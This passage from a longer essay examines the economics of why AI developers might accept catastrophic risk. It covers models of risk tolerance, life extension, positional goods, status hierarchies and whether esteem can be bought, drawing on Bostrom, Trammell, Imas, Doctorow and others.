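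### Whether richer societies buy more safety

If people have more to lose as they get richer, they should be willing to pay more for safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and each improvement makes the world more dangerous unless a planner gives up some consumption to reduce the danger, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for early detection of pandemics. In the main example, giving up half of all possible consumption cuts the risk of catastrophe by three quarters. A society whose technology had doubled could therefore keep its old standard of living, put all the gains into safety, and face half its old risk.

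At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because people are poor enough to value extra goods more. The danger rises with technology. Later, extra goods matter less and the future is worth more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the danger falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with the idea that pollution rises as a country industrialises and then falls as it becomes rich.

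They simulate it with γ at 1.5, starting in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set the risk of catastrophe today at about 0.1 per cent a year, and in the simulation it starts to fall around 2049. Humanity then has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely from now on. A sudden leap forward of ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would spend less time in the dangerous period.

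The outcome again depends on how quickly utility flattens. If γ is above 1, the planner reduces the danger fast enough to give humanity some chance of surviving indefinitely. If utility is logarithmic or flattens more slowly than that, people keep wanting more goods, the planner never gives up enough of them, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

In this simulation the danger comes from having a technology, as it does with nuclear weapons, but the danger from superintelligence may come mainly from building it for the first time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed has an ambiguous effect on risks of this second kind. If each new experiment carries its own fixed chance of disaster, doing all of them sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that if some risky technology already exists, the growth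 rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

A developer is in a very different position from the planner, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. She may also fear her rivals. In a 2019 online discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant objects that fear of conquest can lead countries to build dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". Greater wealth increases what a country would lose in a defeat as well as in a catastrophe.

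### Life extension as a reason to hurry

So far the only reward considered for taking the risk has been more consumption. Jones also considers an AI that improves medicine enough to halve the death rate, from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In this version of the model, the planner faces the extinction risk only once, when people first use the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if the AI also raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year.

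| γ | Lifespan unchanged | Lifespan doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, the prospect of a longer life makes the planner willing to take several times as much risk. Extra goods are worth little to people who already have plenty, but extra years of life are "in the same units" as the years they stand to lose. In Jones's model, even someone so rich that more consumption would add nothing to her well-being would accept a 25 per cent risk to halve her death rate.

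This result depends on how much she cares about the future. Jones assumes that people discount it at 1 per cent a year, in addition to the chance of dying. In the model, people who care more about the future accept less risk if AI does not improve their health. But if AI halves the death rate, caring more about the future can make risks of over 90 per cent acceptable, because distant years of life count for much more. Part of the reason is that Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so lower mortality also makes the population grow faster. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan is worth a risk of up to 50 per cent.

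In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, a common comparison. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die too. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations for other work. His calculation is therefore an incomplete guide to policy, but quite a good guide to what a selfish developer might want.

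He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. Superintelligent medicine could perhaps give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and so about 1,400 more years of life. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

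Averages can make terrible gambles look attractive. By the same arithmetic, people would gain on average from a technology that was certain to kill 96 of every 100 of them and gave the other four 1,400 years each. Bostrom says few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately, and his later models give less weight to additional years. If a person discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, the 97 per cent limit falls to about 44 per cent.

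A developer can usually also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's basic model of timing, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is a person's yearly risk of death before the launch, *m*₁ is her yearly risk after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. Suppose she has 40 years left, success would give her 1,400, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year. She should launch when the risk has fallen to 19 per cent. That means waiting a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50 per cent, or about eight months if it starts at 20 per cent.

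The risk she should accept also depends on her age. With the same rate of safety progress, someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13 per cent, while someone with 20 years left should launch at 32 per cent. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He adds that some individuals may have personal reasons to hurry, such as glory, profit or influence.

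These numbers are much lower than 97 per cent, but still enormous by the standards of any other industry. Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and does not recommend launching as soon as possible. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can test the system itself, so many of his later models favour a pause of months or a few years at that point.

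Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also found that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take larger gambles than would make sense for humanity. Binder was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few per cent could be rational even for humanity. He worries that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, presumably because a selfish developer might then launch a system she would otherwise have thought too risky.

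People do not always want what is best for them according to such models. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström writes that he is 58 and that the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65. He calls the case for speeding up, in present circumstances, "abhorrent". A person may care about her children or people not yet born, or refuse to risk other people's lives for her own sake. Fear of condemnation might also deter her, but only if it outweighed the hope of living for centuries.

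That hope might fade if people came to feel they had lived long enough. Some people think a life of about seventy years is complete and further years add little. Bostrom suspects they are thinking of the illness and loneliness that often come with old age now. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. If sick people are so unwilling to give up time, healthy people with centuries ahead of them may well want more of it too.

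People who are already rich therefore have little reason to gamble for money, at least if their wants follow something like the bounded curve. But their money cannot yet stop them ageing, so they may still have a selfish reason to hurry. Being rich does not remove that reason, because wealth makes both the years they might gain and the years they might lose more enjoyable. Poor people have reason to accept the gamble for both money and longer life, but they are not the ones deciding whether to launch.

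Better medicine could change this if it arrived before superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. It might then make sense to delay the launch by up to 50 years, since most people could expect to live to see it. In a world where everyone was already rich and long-lived, a selfish person would have very little to gain by rushing. Today's developers do not live in that world, and some hope that superintelligence will create it.

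### Wants that have no limit

The bounded curve describes wants that can be satisfied, but some people may also have wants that no amount of resources would satisfy. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, models people with both kinds. They want basic goods, such as food and shelter, which are worth less to them the more they have. They also want things such as simulated copies of themselves or distant societies that live by their own culture, and each additional one is worth as much to them as the last.

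In Forethought's example, someone with $10,000 spends $400 on basic goods and $9,600 on wants that have no limit. A dictator with $100 trillion also spends $400 on basic goods and the rest on those unlimited wants. Even one such want will take up almost all of a person's spending once she is rich enough, however modest she is about everything else. So a developer who lives simply might still have a use for any fortune she could get.

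A person like this hardly responds to growth in Drexler's game. If she values each unit of resources as much as the last, trying to seize 90 per cent is worthwhile when the chance of failure is below 71 per cent if the total grows to 1.5, and below 44 per cent if it grows to 1,000. The limit never falls below 44 per cent, however rich the world becomes. If she cared only about resources, she would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of losing everything for a 0.1 per cent chance of having slightly more than a thousand times as much.

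Forethought expects such people to take riskier strategies and to trade a safe share of nearby resources for a chance at far more resources further out in space. As a result, they may end up controlling most resources. Something similar could happen among AI companies if the founders who take the largest gambles also end up leading the field.

But it is far from certain that people will turn out this way. Forethought notes that people today tend to spend a roughly fixed share of their money on each kind of thing, even when prices change. For example, they rarely give away much more of their income when they learn that some charities do far more good than they had thought. Forethought is also very unsure what people will want once they are enormously rich.

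How much risk a person would take to shape the whole future depends on what she wants from it. If she wants humanity to flourish for millions of years, extinction would be far worse for her than for someone who cares only about her own lifetime, and she would lose almost nothing by waiting a decade to make the launch safer. If she wants the future to follow her own plan, she has much more reason to hurry. Suppose she thinks that waiting until the system is completely safe would leave her only a 30 per cent chance of launching before her rivals, and she values a future under their control no more than extinction. She then does better to launch now if the risk of extinction is below 70 per cent.

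## Positional goods: things that cannot be made plentiful

If fast cars become cheap, anyone can have one, but lower prices don't help someone who wants the fastest car in town. Hirsch, who coined the term *positional good*, built a theory of growth around this difference in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). His material economy consists of goods such as shoes, washing machines and aspirin, whose supply rising productivity can keep increasing. His positional economy consists of whatever is scarce in an absolute or socially imposed sense, or gets worse as more people use it, such as senior jobs, Old Masters and quiet country lanes.

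Hirsch thought crowding was a large part of why growth disappoints people. The first family to move to a suburb gets clear roads and a view of fields. By the time a thousand families have followed, the roads are jammed and the fields have become houses, so nobody has what the first family paid for. He compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Education can go the same way. If an employer wants the best tenth of the applicants and every applicant now has a school certificate, the employer starts asking for a degree, and students spend three more years reaching the same place in the queue. (They may also learn something, which people on tiptoe do not.)

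Growth also makes positional goods more expensive. Suppose a town bakes 1,000 loaves a day, and its people offer a tenth of them for the ten front-row seats at the theatre. Each seat costs ten loaves. If better ovens raise output to 10,000 loaves, a seat costs 100, but the front row still holds only ten people. If the townspeople then have all the bread they want and offer half of it for the seats, the price rises to 500.

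Thorstein Veblen had described the motive behind such bidding in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). Aristocrats had once shown their rank by conspicuously not working, while the rising urban middle classes showed theirs by conspicuous consumption, buying things partly so that other people would see they could afford them. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, borrows the critic Dave Hickey's modern example that nobody buys an Armani suit as a better way of keeping warm. Like Keynes after him, Veblen saw that no general rise in wealth could satisfy a wish to outdo everyone else.

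The economist Robert Frank showed how this spending spreads even among people who are not envious. When the rich build bigger houses, people just below them revise their idea of an adequate house, and so on down the scale. Much of the spending is defensive, because good schools tend to be in expensive areas and a family that does not keep up may have to send its children to a worse one. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank argues that such spending often does other people real economic harm as well as hurting their feelings, and he proposes a remedy modelled on the charges governments impose on polluters.

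### A race between two spenders

Economists describe such a person by letting her utility depend both on what she consumes and on how that compares with the average:

*u* = *f*(*c*, *c*/*a*)

Here *c* is her consumption and *a* is the average consumption of the people she compares herself with, including herself. For a simple version, take the bounded curve used earlier for wealth and add the ratio to it:

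*u* = (1 − 1/*c*) + *c*/*a*

Ann and Beth compare themselves only with each other, and each consumes 100 times as much as a typical person today. Either can double her consumption by working harder, but she would lose leisure worth 0.1 to her.

| | Ann's utility | Beth's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both consume 100 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Ann doubles, Beth does not | 2.23 | 1.66 |
| Both double | 1.90 | 1.90 |

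When Ann doubles her consumption, Beth becomes worse off even though she still has everything she owned before. Beth can recover most of the loss by doubling hers too, but then neither is ahead, and both have given up leisure for goods they hardly notice. Each does better by spending more, whatever the other does. If a tax cost each of them more than 0.24 for doubling, neither would double, so neither would pay the tax.

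If Ann and Beth were only as rich as a typical person today, the same race would leave both better off, because doubling their consumption would add 0.5 to the first part of the formula, far more than the lost leisure takes away. At 100 times today's level, doubling adds only 0.005. But consuming twice as much as the other still adds a third of a unit through the ratio, however rich they both are. So a developer who cares about the ratio, and whose rivals are growing rich too, could still value a second fortune highly even if it did nothing for her comfort.

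### How much people care about being ahead

In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health. Respondents chose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the first, giving up half their possible income to be ahead of other people. Far fewer would accept less holiday time to have more than others. Respondents cared most about relative position in attractiveness and intelligence.

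The blog post *Mea Culpa* reports that health and safety were among the least positional subjects in a 2005 survey by Solnick and Hemenway. A longer life is therefore probably worth having even if everyone else lives longer too.

People at a Harvard school may be unusually competitive. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany. Respondents could choose €3,000 a month while others received €2,000, choose €4,000 while others received €6,000, or say they had no preference. The €3,000 option, which paid less but put them ahead of others, was chosen by 32.8 per cent. The share who preferred to be ahead of others was 25.3 per cent for leisure and 16.4 per cent for debt. Their own child's IQ was the only subject on which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one.

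Behringer and colleagues also found that people who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose the higher relative income, which suggests that the question measures what it is meant to measure. People who were satisfied with their own income were also more likely to choose it, at least once the analysis controlled for their other attitudes. If having enough money makes people freer to care about rank, abundance could increase the demand for position as well as its price.

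*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* is more sceptical, arguing that survey answers depend on how the survey is constructed and what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. For example, millions of people have moved from poor countries to rich ones, where they often start near the bottom, and hardly anyone moves the other way to feel rich. The surveys show only that a large minority of people say they would pay heavily for rank.

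There is also evidence from happiness surveys. Luttmer (2004), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, combined surveys of American couples, carried out in waves between 1987 and 1994, with estimates of average earnings in their local areas, each of about 100,000 people. The 8,944 respondents rated their lives on a seven-point scale from very unhappy to very happy. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* gives the coefficient on the logarithm of local earnings as −0.21, so a doubling of neighbours' earnings went with a fall of about 0.15 on the happiness measure. Because the surveys returned to the same people, Luttmer could rule out the explanation that gloomy people choose to live in rich areas.

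Later work casts doubt on whether neighbours' incomes affect well-being. *Where the streets have no name* also used American data and found that incomes in the surrounding area, whether a postcode or one of Luttmer's larger areas, had no effect on people's own well-being. In an experiment, people were much more likely to compare their incomes with those of family, friends, colleagues and people their own age than with those of people in the same street or town. These findings seriously challenge Luttmer's result, but not the idea that people care about rank. They also suggest that the founder of an AI company compares herself with other founders, so making the general public rich would do little to satisfy her.

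### Copying machines and virtual worlds

John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of intelligent agents, argues that scarcity moves and does not disappear. He draws on a 1958 short story in which two devices appear outside a city hall, each able to make a perfect copy of anything, including the other device. Within hours nobody lacks any material thing, but people are soon busy again, selling one another variety and novelty. Similarly, a medieval bookmaker with unlimited parchment would next run short of scribes. When people have all the goods they want, Wentworth argues, they run short of status. A duplicator can copy a degree certificate, but not the achievement it stands for.

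How much of its value a positional good would keep if households had duplicators depends on why it is scarce. A duplicator could not add beachfront plots, because nature limits their number. A convincing virtual beach might satisfy someone who only wanted to hear the waves, but not someone who wanted to invite guests to a real one. An essay published by Edge expresses similar doubt that virtual substitutes for original paintings and lakeside mansions in Zurich will be good enough.

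First place in a race is scarce by definition. Giving everyone a copy of the medal would not make them all winners. Virtual worlds could produce a million winners a day by holding a million races, but each race would still have only one.

Limited editions are scarce because somebody decided to stop making them. If perfect copies of a numbered print can't be told from the originals, the edition stays limited only if there is a trusted record of which prints are original. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) lists such records, secured by cryptography, among the things that stay valuable when machines can produce almost anything cheaply. Scarcity is easier to maintain in a virtual world, where the owner can write a rule that only ten golden swords will ever exist.

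Anyone can announce a limited edition, so limited editions in general are not scarce. The value of each depends on whether other people want that particular one. Artificial scarcity of things people need is a greater worry. Wentworth expects more lobbying for rules that keep competitors out, because creating a shortage is one of the few ways left to get rich in a world of plenty. For example, a company with a patent on a medicine that costs nothing to make could still charge a high price for it.

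Experiments suggest that artificial scarcity raises what people will pay for a product even when the scarcity is unrelated to its quality. Chicago Booth's *How Human Psychology Explains Exclusive Brands and Exclusionary Policies* describes an experiment in which 274 people who had just earned $15 in an unrelated study could bid up to that amount for a T-shirt made for the experiment. In one group, anyone could bid. In another, people could bid only if they first signalled that they wanted the shirt. In a third, the experimenters barred some people from bidding at random. Average bids were highest in the group with random exclusion.

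Imas and Madarász (2024), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, found that barring some bidders from a T-shirt auction raised expected revenue more than adding competitors did, even though less competition would normally lower the price. The bidders were anonymous, so they were not showing off, and they were excluded at random, so exclusion was no sign that the shirt was good. In related experiments, according to Imas, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product once they learned that others would be excluded. He thinks they enjoyed having something that other people wanted and could not get. The participants were buying a T-shirt with money they had just been given, so the result may not apply to large fortunes. But if this is the pleasure people are after, they would lose it if everyone were given the same goods.

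### Paying for a human being

Imas and Graelin Mandel ran another experiment in which people bid for physical art prints. They varied how many copies supposedly existed and how much AI contributed to the work. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made art by 44 per cent and of AI-generated art by 21 per cent. Imas attributes this gap to AI work feeling endlessly reproducible, whatever the seller says about the number of copies. But people still paid extra for a unique AI print, so a machine-made thing can be a positional good too.

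He uses this result to predict where people will spend their money when machines make most goods. He told Patel that the "relational sector", goods and services that are worth more because a human helped produce them, is one candidate for what stays scarce. Its workers might include therapists, teachers, tailors, waiters and live performers.

The prediction is based on what happened to farming. About 40 per cent of American workers were in agriculture in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent are now. As food became cheaper, people could eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things, which created jobs for the children of former farmers. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes over 75 per cent of such shifts between industries to people wanting different things as they get richer, and the rest to changes in relative prices. The richest fifth of American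 households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Starbucks tried running its cafes with more machines and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas.

The economist Vincenzo Alfano and the philosopher Pietro Maffettone imagine an extreme case in which everyone owns a machine that produces any good, and most services, for free. Designer trainers would no longer impress anyone, but each person would still have only 24 hours in a day. People would therefore compete for things that require other people's time, and get them mostly by giving their own time in exchange. One small sign of this already is that some shirtmakers will embroider a customer's initials on a machine-made shirt, which makes it look handmade. Alfano and Maffettone accept that their argument would fail if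 the machine could also copy human beings.

Catalini and colleagues reach a status economy by a different argument. They divide work by whether anyone can measure how well it was done. Machines will learn to do measurable tasks cheaply, however prestigious those tasks used to be. Some people would then earn their living in the "non-measurable economy", where value depends on status, human connection and coordination. The boundary between the two kinds of work will move, because AI keeps making more things measurable.

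These predictions treat two reasons for wanting a human as one. A collector may want a handmade vase because her friends cannot have it, whereas a frightened patient may want a human nurse and be happy for every other patient to have one too. The T-shirts and prints are evidence about the collector's motive but provide very little evidence about the patient's, although care and teaching account for most of the jobs that Imas hopes will last.

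### Better machines as rivals to human company

Carl Shulman, who studies how advanced AI might change the economy, objects that people will prefer machine services once these are far better than what humans can offer. The many people who say they want a human doctor are imagining a machine about as good as the doctor they have.

Trammell develops a similar objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Enjoying something takes time, and time spent on one thing is not available for another. Let *h* be the share of her time that a person spends on human performances, and let *N* be the value of a whole life spent on machine-made experiences, on a scale where a whole life of human ones is worth 1. Her total is then

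(1 − *h*) × *N* + *h*

If *N* is greater than 1, every hour with the human performers makes her worse off, so she would not go even if the tickets were free. Few people would go back to travelling by horse even if the horses were free. Trammell thinks many people who like driverless taxis would already turn down a free ride with a human driver. Appetite and space in the home are limited, like time, so a human chef's meal has to be better than the machine-made meal it replaces.

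He also doubts that people will run out of new things to want from machines. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that once people had all the horses, cheese and yurts they could use, they would spend nearly all their income on singers. A thousand years later people spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors came up with cars and telephones. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 per cent of national income. Original Coca-Cola, which only its maker can supply, fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth, as other companies invented new drinks.

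Imas replies that workers' share of all income may fall, and that he predicts only that human services will remain a substantial part of rich economies. He points out that billionaires, who could buy almost anything, spend heavily on handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. Trammell answers in the comments that billionaires can buy only what exists now, and that nobody could have learned how an American spends $40,000 a year today by watching a rich man in medieval England. Trammell is probably right over centuries, since every earlier forecast of this kind would have failed, but Imas may still be right about the next few decades.

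Even if Trammell is right, people will not stop competing for position, because many machine-made goods are also positional. Forethought calls some of them "contest goods" and gives legal services, weapons, marketing and beauty products as examples. If both sides in a lawsuit hire ten times as many AI lawyers, neither is more likely to win. At some point, hiring more lawyers may make no difference, because the evidence decides the case. But in a war, the bigger spender might become almost certain to win, and then each side would always have a reason to add another weapon.

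The rich can also compete through what they own instead of what they consume. People accept lower returns for the pleasure of owning a football club, a racehorse or a newspaper, and Trammell suspects that a similar motive partly drove the founding of SpaceX and Blue Origin. The purest form of this competition is trying to rank among the world's richest people. He expects wealth to collect among those who compete this way, because they invest their money while others spend it. A leading AI company would suit them well, since it could make them richer and would also be prestigious to own.

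### Whether one person's rank must cost another's

Wentworth describes status as a zero-sum game, in which one person can gain only if somebody else loses. A badge confers no status if everyone has it. But he also suggests getting around this by creating more groups with their own standards. A barista at a fashionable cafe can then rank high among people who care about coffee, and the head of a central bank among economists, though neither has much status in the other's group.

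*Parallel Status Hierarchies* (Kaufman, 2018) explains how this could work. The hundred people in a village cannot all believe they are the most important villager, but they can all believe that any villager ranks above any outsider. People in the next village can believe the same about their own village, as can birdwatchers and folk dancers about their own groups. Everyone then spends most of their time among people who rank them fairly high.

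Dividing people into more hierarchies does not by itself improve their average position. Splitting a hierarchy of a hundred people into ten hierarchies of ten puts ten people first instead of one, but it also puts ten last, and the average position is still in the middle. People gain only if they give more weight to the contests they do well in. If Ann is better at chess and Beth at running, and each cares mainly about the one she is better at, both can be ahead. People already seem to do something like this. It may be why so many drivers think they are better than average, since a cautious driver and a fast one judge themselves by different standards.

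The escape is incomplete because the wider ranking persists. Kaufman notes that even someone whose whole social life is folk dancing still thinks of a senator or film star as important. He pictures local status as an addition to global status that counts only among people who recognise it, so a champion dancer gets no credit for it at a birdwatchers' meeting. Small groups can also reward the wrong things. In *The Melancholy of Subculture Society*, Gwern observes that the internet unites people who admire eating disorders as well as people who write free software.

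A stranger proposal is to fill the lowest social ranks with machines. *everyone can be high status in utopia* imagines artificial beings without moral worth, perhaps because they are not conscious, who would happily look up to any human who wanted it. The essay argues that this might work because people compare themselves with those in their own social circle and are easily persuaded that something is a person. Some readers found the idea repellent, and one pointed out that machinery is already an underclass of this kind. Admiration from beings designed to give it would probably not satisfy anyone, for reasons that concern esteem more than rank.

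In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do in a world where technology had solved every practical problem. He treats the wish to have more than others as one reason people might want a higher income however rich they already were. That wish would keep them in work only if somebody still wanted to pay for human labour, perhaps because some customers insist on a human. Contests could also give people something to strive for. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with her own strokes, so a robot that drops it in is no help to her. A competition for rank therefore need not be a waste, even though its ranks are fixed. Members of a chess club, for example, can enjoy playing without becoming champion.

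Competition in golf and chess is harmless because players who lose can come back next week, and because there can always be another tournament. A developer may instead want to be the first to build superintelligence, which only one person or team can do, and only once. Adding smaller hierarchies would not create another such position, and abundance would not make it any less desirable. By delaying, she could easily lose the chance to be first, even if she lost little else.

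## Esteem, friendship and love: whether they can be bought

The first person to build superintelligence would be famous, but people might still despise her for the risk she took. The argument that social sanctions would restrain risky development under material abundance assumes that she could not buy their regard, because people have to give it freely. This is truer of some kinds of regard than of others.

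### Respect and fear

*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of deference. *Dominance* is deference that someone gets by force or threats, while *prestige* is deference that people give freely, usually to someone with skills worth learning. A young hunter learns more by copying the best hunter in the camp than by copying an average one, but the best hunter has to put up with his company. Learners therefore flatter skilled people and do them favours in exchange for staying close to them.

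People can gain influence by being respected or by being feared. Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, put 191 students into 36 groups of strangers. Each student first ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, and every member got a $5 bonus if the group's ranking scored well. Afterwards the students rated one another on statements such as "I respect and admire him/her" and "I'm afraid of him/her". The researchers also compared each student's private ranking with the group's to see whose opinions had prevailed.

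The students thought that both dominant and prestigious members had been influential. Perceived influence had a correlation of 0.68 with dominance and 0.57 with prestige, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For influence on the group's actual ranking, the correlation was only 0.17 for both. But only prestige went with being liked, with a correlation of 0.73 compared with about zero for dominance.

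Fear may also become less effective at gaining status over time. In *On the dynamics of social hierarchy*, Redhead, Cheng and colleagues followed 263 students in 66 project groups through a 16-week semester. At the start, dominant and prestigious students both ranked higher in their groups. Later, prestige continued to raise a student's rank, but dominance had no clear effect. However, nobody in these groups could dismiss anyone else, and a person with formal power to reward and punish might rely on fear for much longer.

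Redhead and colleagues also found that rank raised a student's later prestige more strongly than prestige raised rank. When others defer to someone, people seem to take it as a sign that she deserves it. A speaker at a conference of the Cultural Evolution Society (2024) described a large online experiment in which prestige became concentrated in a few highly influential people, who were usually but not always skilled. A developer who ended up in charge of something important might therefore win some sincere admiration just by holding that position.

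### What money can do for a reputation

In *The Economy of Esteem* (2004), Brennan and Pettit call esteem an "untradeable commodity". In a summary on P2P Foundation's *Economy of Esteem*, they add that the esteem people receive depends on their performance, publicity and presentation. A rich person can buy a good deal of help with publicity and presentation.

In their earlier article, Brennan and Pettit describe three favours that people can choose to do for one another and that tend to produce esteem. They can pay attention to someone's best work and ignore her embarrassing early efforts. They can praise her to others. They can also associate with her so that she gains some of their good reputation, as when a Nobel laureate invites a younger scientist to collaborate.

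Paying for these favours openly defeats the purpose. If readers learn that a publisher paid a famous professor to praise a book, the praise does not help the book. The exchange can work if the buyer hides it, but it can also work without anyone being dishonest. Suppose a developer funds a research institute. The researchers who like her stay and praise her sincerely, while those who dislike her leave or never apply. As a result, she hears a great deal of praise without having paid anyone to give it.

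Patronage of this kind may become more common. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Cowen (2026) expects universities to lose much of their standing and philosophers to depend on companies, religious bodies, wealthy patrons and spouses, as they did for most of history. Patrons can decide which philosophers have time to write, even though they cannot control what those philosophers think of them.

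Gifts to the public are a less certain way to win esteem. Brennan and Pettit discuss the philosopher Jon Elster's remark that "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress". They think this is often wrong about skill, since a pianist who is obviously showing off may still play beautifully. It is more plausible about virtue, because people who think someone is being kind only to win their approval have less reason to believe that she is kind. *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem* (2018) similarly argues that good deeds done to shape a reputation earn little esteem, because esteem depends on what people believe someone's real intentions are.

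The novelist Doctorow (2016) is more cynical. In *Wealth Inequality Is Even Worse in Reputation Economies*, he observes that a rich heir who gives away a couple of million he won't miss becomes a hero, while a poor person who takes in a foster child gets almost no recognition. If he is right about the present, abundance might still make such gifts less effective, because few people would need the money. Cheng, in *Dominance, prestige, and leveling*, describes the "Big Man" leaders of many small-scale societies, who cannot force anyone to obey, so they keep their followers only by being useful to them. In a world of plenty, a developer would have trouble leading this way unless she controlled something still scarce, such as land or important jobs.

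A developer could also try to influence what people judge her on. Brennan and Pettit note that academics who publish little tend to argue that teaching is important, often sincerely. The developer could ask people to judge her by the diseases her system had cured, and to compare her with rivals who took larger risks. She could pay for this argument to reach everybody without buying anyone's opinion.

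### A currency made of esteem

In the novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, Doctorow (2003) imagines a society that has abolished death and scarcity and replaced money with a score called Whuffie. Computers calculate each person's score by reading the minds of everyone who knows of them. The narrator, Julius, argues that Whuffie captures what money was really for. He says that in the old days someone who was broke but respected would not starve, and no amount of money could buy security or peace for someone who was rich but hated.

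People can run out of Whuffie. Julius earns plenty by composing symphonies and writing theses, then loses most of it by drinking, hogging library terminals and pestering professors. His friend Dan persuades isolated communities to join the new society, and at first his score has too many zeros to fit on Julius's display. Some ten years later nobody is interested in Dan's work and he has almost no Whuffie left. When Dan meets Julius's young girlfriend, she discreetly wipes her hand on her jeans, but she also makes him coffee. Julius is still his friend despite the low score, and the couple give him somewhere to sleep.

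Doctorow later wrote that Whuffie "would make a terrible currency". People who have a lot of it get more chances to earn it, because others invite them to lead things. They can then take credit for successes and blame subordinates for failures. He writes that Whuffie in the novel ends up with people who flatter, cajole or terrorise their way to the top. He thinks real reputations work similarly, since some famous businesspeople go bankrupt, ruin their investors and promptly raise another fortune. One reader objected that a reputation system is meant to prevent this, but it can't do so when admirers ignore the losses.

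A reputation is also poor protection against someone who needs it only once. Doctorow describes a fraud on the auction site eBay, in which a seller trades honestly in cheap goods for years and collects excellent ratings. He then lists a batch of expensive items, takes the buyers' money and disappears. Similarly, a developer could build a spotless record with safe products and then risk it on one dangerous launch. If the launch gave her everything she wanted, she might have little use for her reputation afterward.

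The novel suggests another way the developer could escape condemnation. Volunteers run the rides at Disney World for as long as the visitors approve. Visitors would revile anyone who took over a ride and made it worse, but a newcomer whose radical approach improved it could replace the old team. Visitors judge the takeover by its results, and people who had survived a developer's gamble and become rich might judge the gamble the same way.

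A person's Whuffie varies with who is looking. The score that Julius sees for a stranger depends on how highly the people he respects think of that stranger. Suppose half the world respects only people who condemn a reckless developer, and the other half respects only people who admire her. She then has almost no Whuffie among the first half and an enormous amount among the second, and she can choose which half to live among.

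### When people need one another less

Today, people often stay with someone because they cannot afford to leave. An engineer who thinks her employer has done something unforgivable may stay because she has a mortgage, and a husband may stay in his marriage because he could not pay the rent alone. Cheng and colleagues explain dominance partly in this way, arguing that subordinates give in to protect things that matter more to them, such as their children or livelihoods.

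Abundance would remove many of these reasons, so shunning should become more common. The engineer could resign and lose only interesting work, and the husband could have his own house.

But the person they shunned would need them less too. Julius's claim that nobody rich and hated could buy peace was plausible when a rich man's cooks, doctors and guards were all people who might hate him. With machines to cook, treat her illnesses and watch the gate, a developer could live comfortably without anyone's cooperation. If abundance cut the harm each refusal does to her by four fifths, five times as many people would have to refuse to do her as much harm as they would today.

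People may also have less reason to admire experts. If learners defer to skilled people partly to gain access to them, they should defer less when a machine can teach them better. Cowen says that probably no priest knows the Bible as well as the strongest AI models do. He expects believers to take their questions to the models, so that priests, rabbis and imams lose some of their authority. Disapproval from a priest or a professor would then restrain people less.

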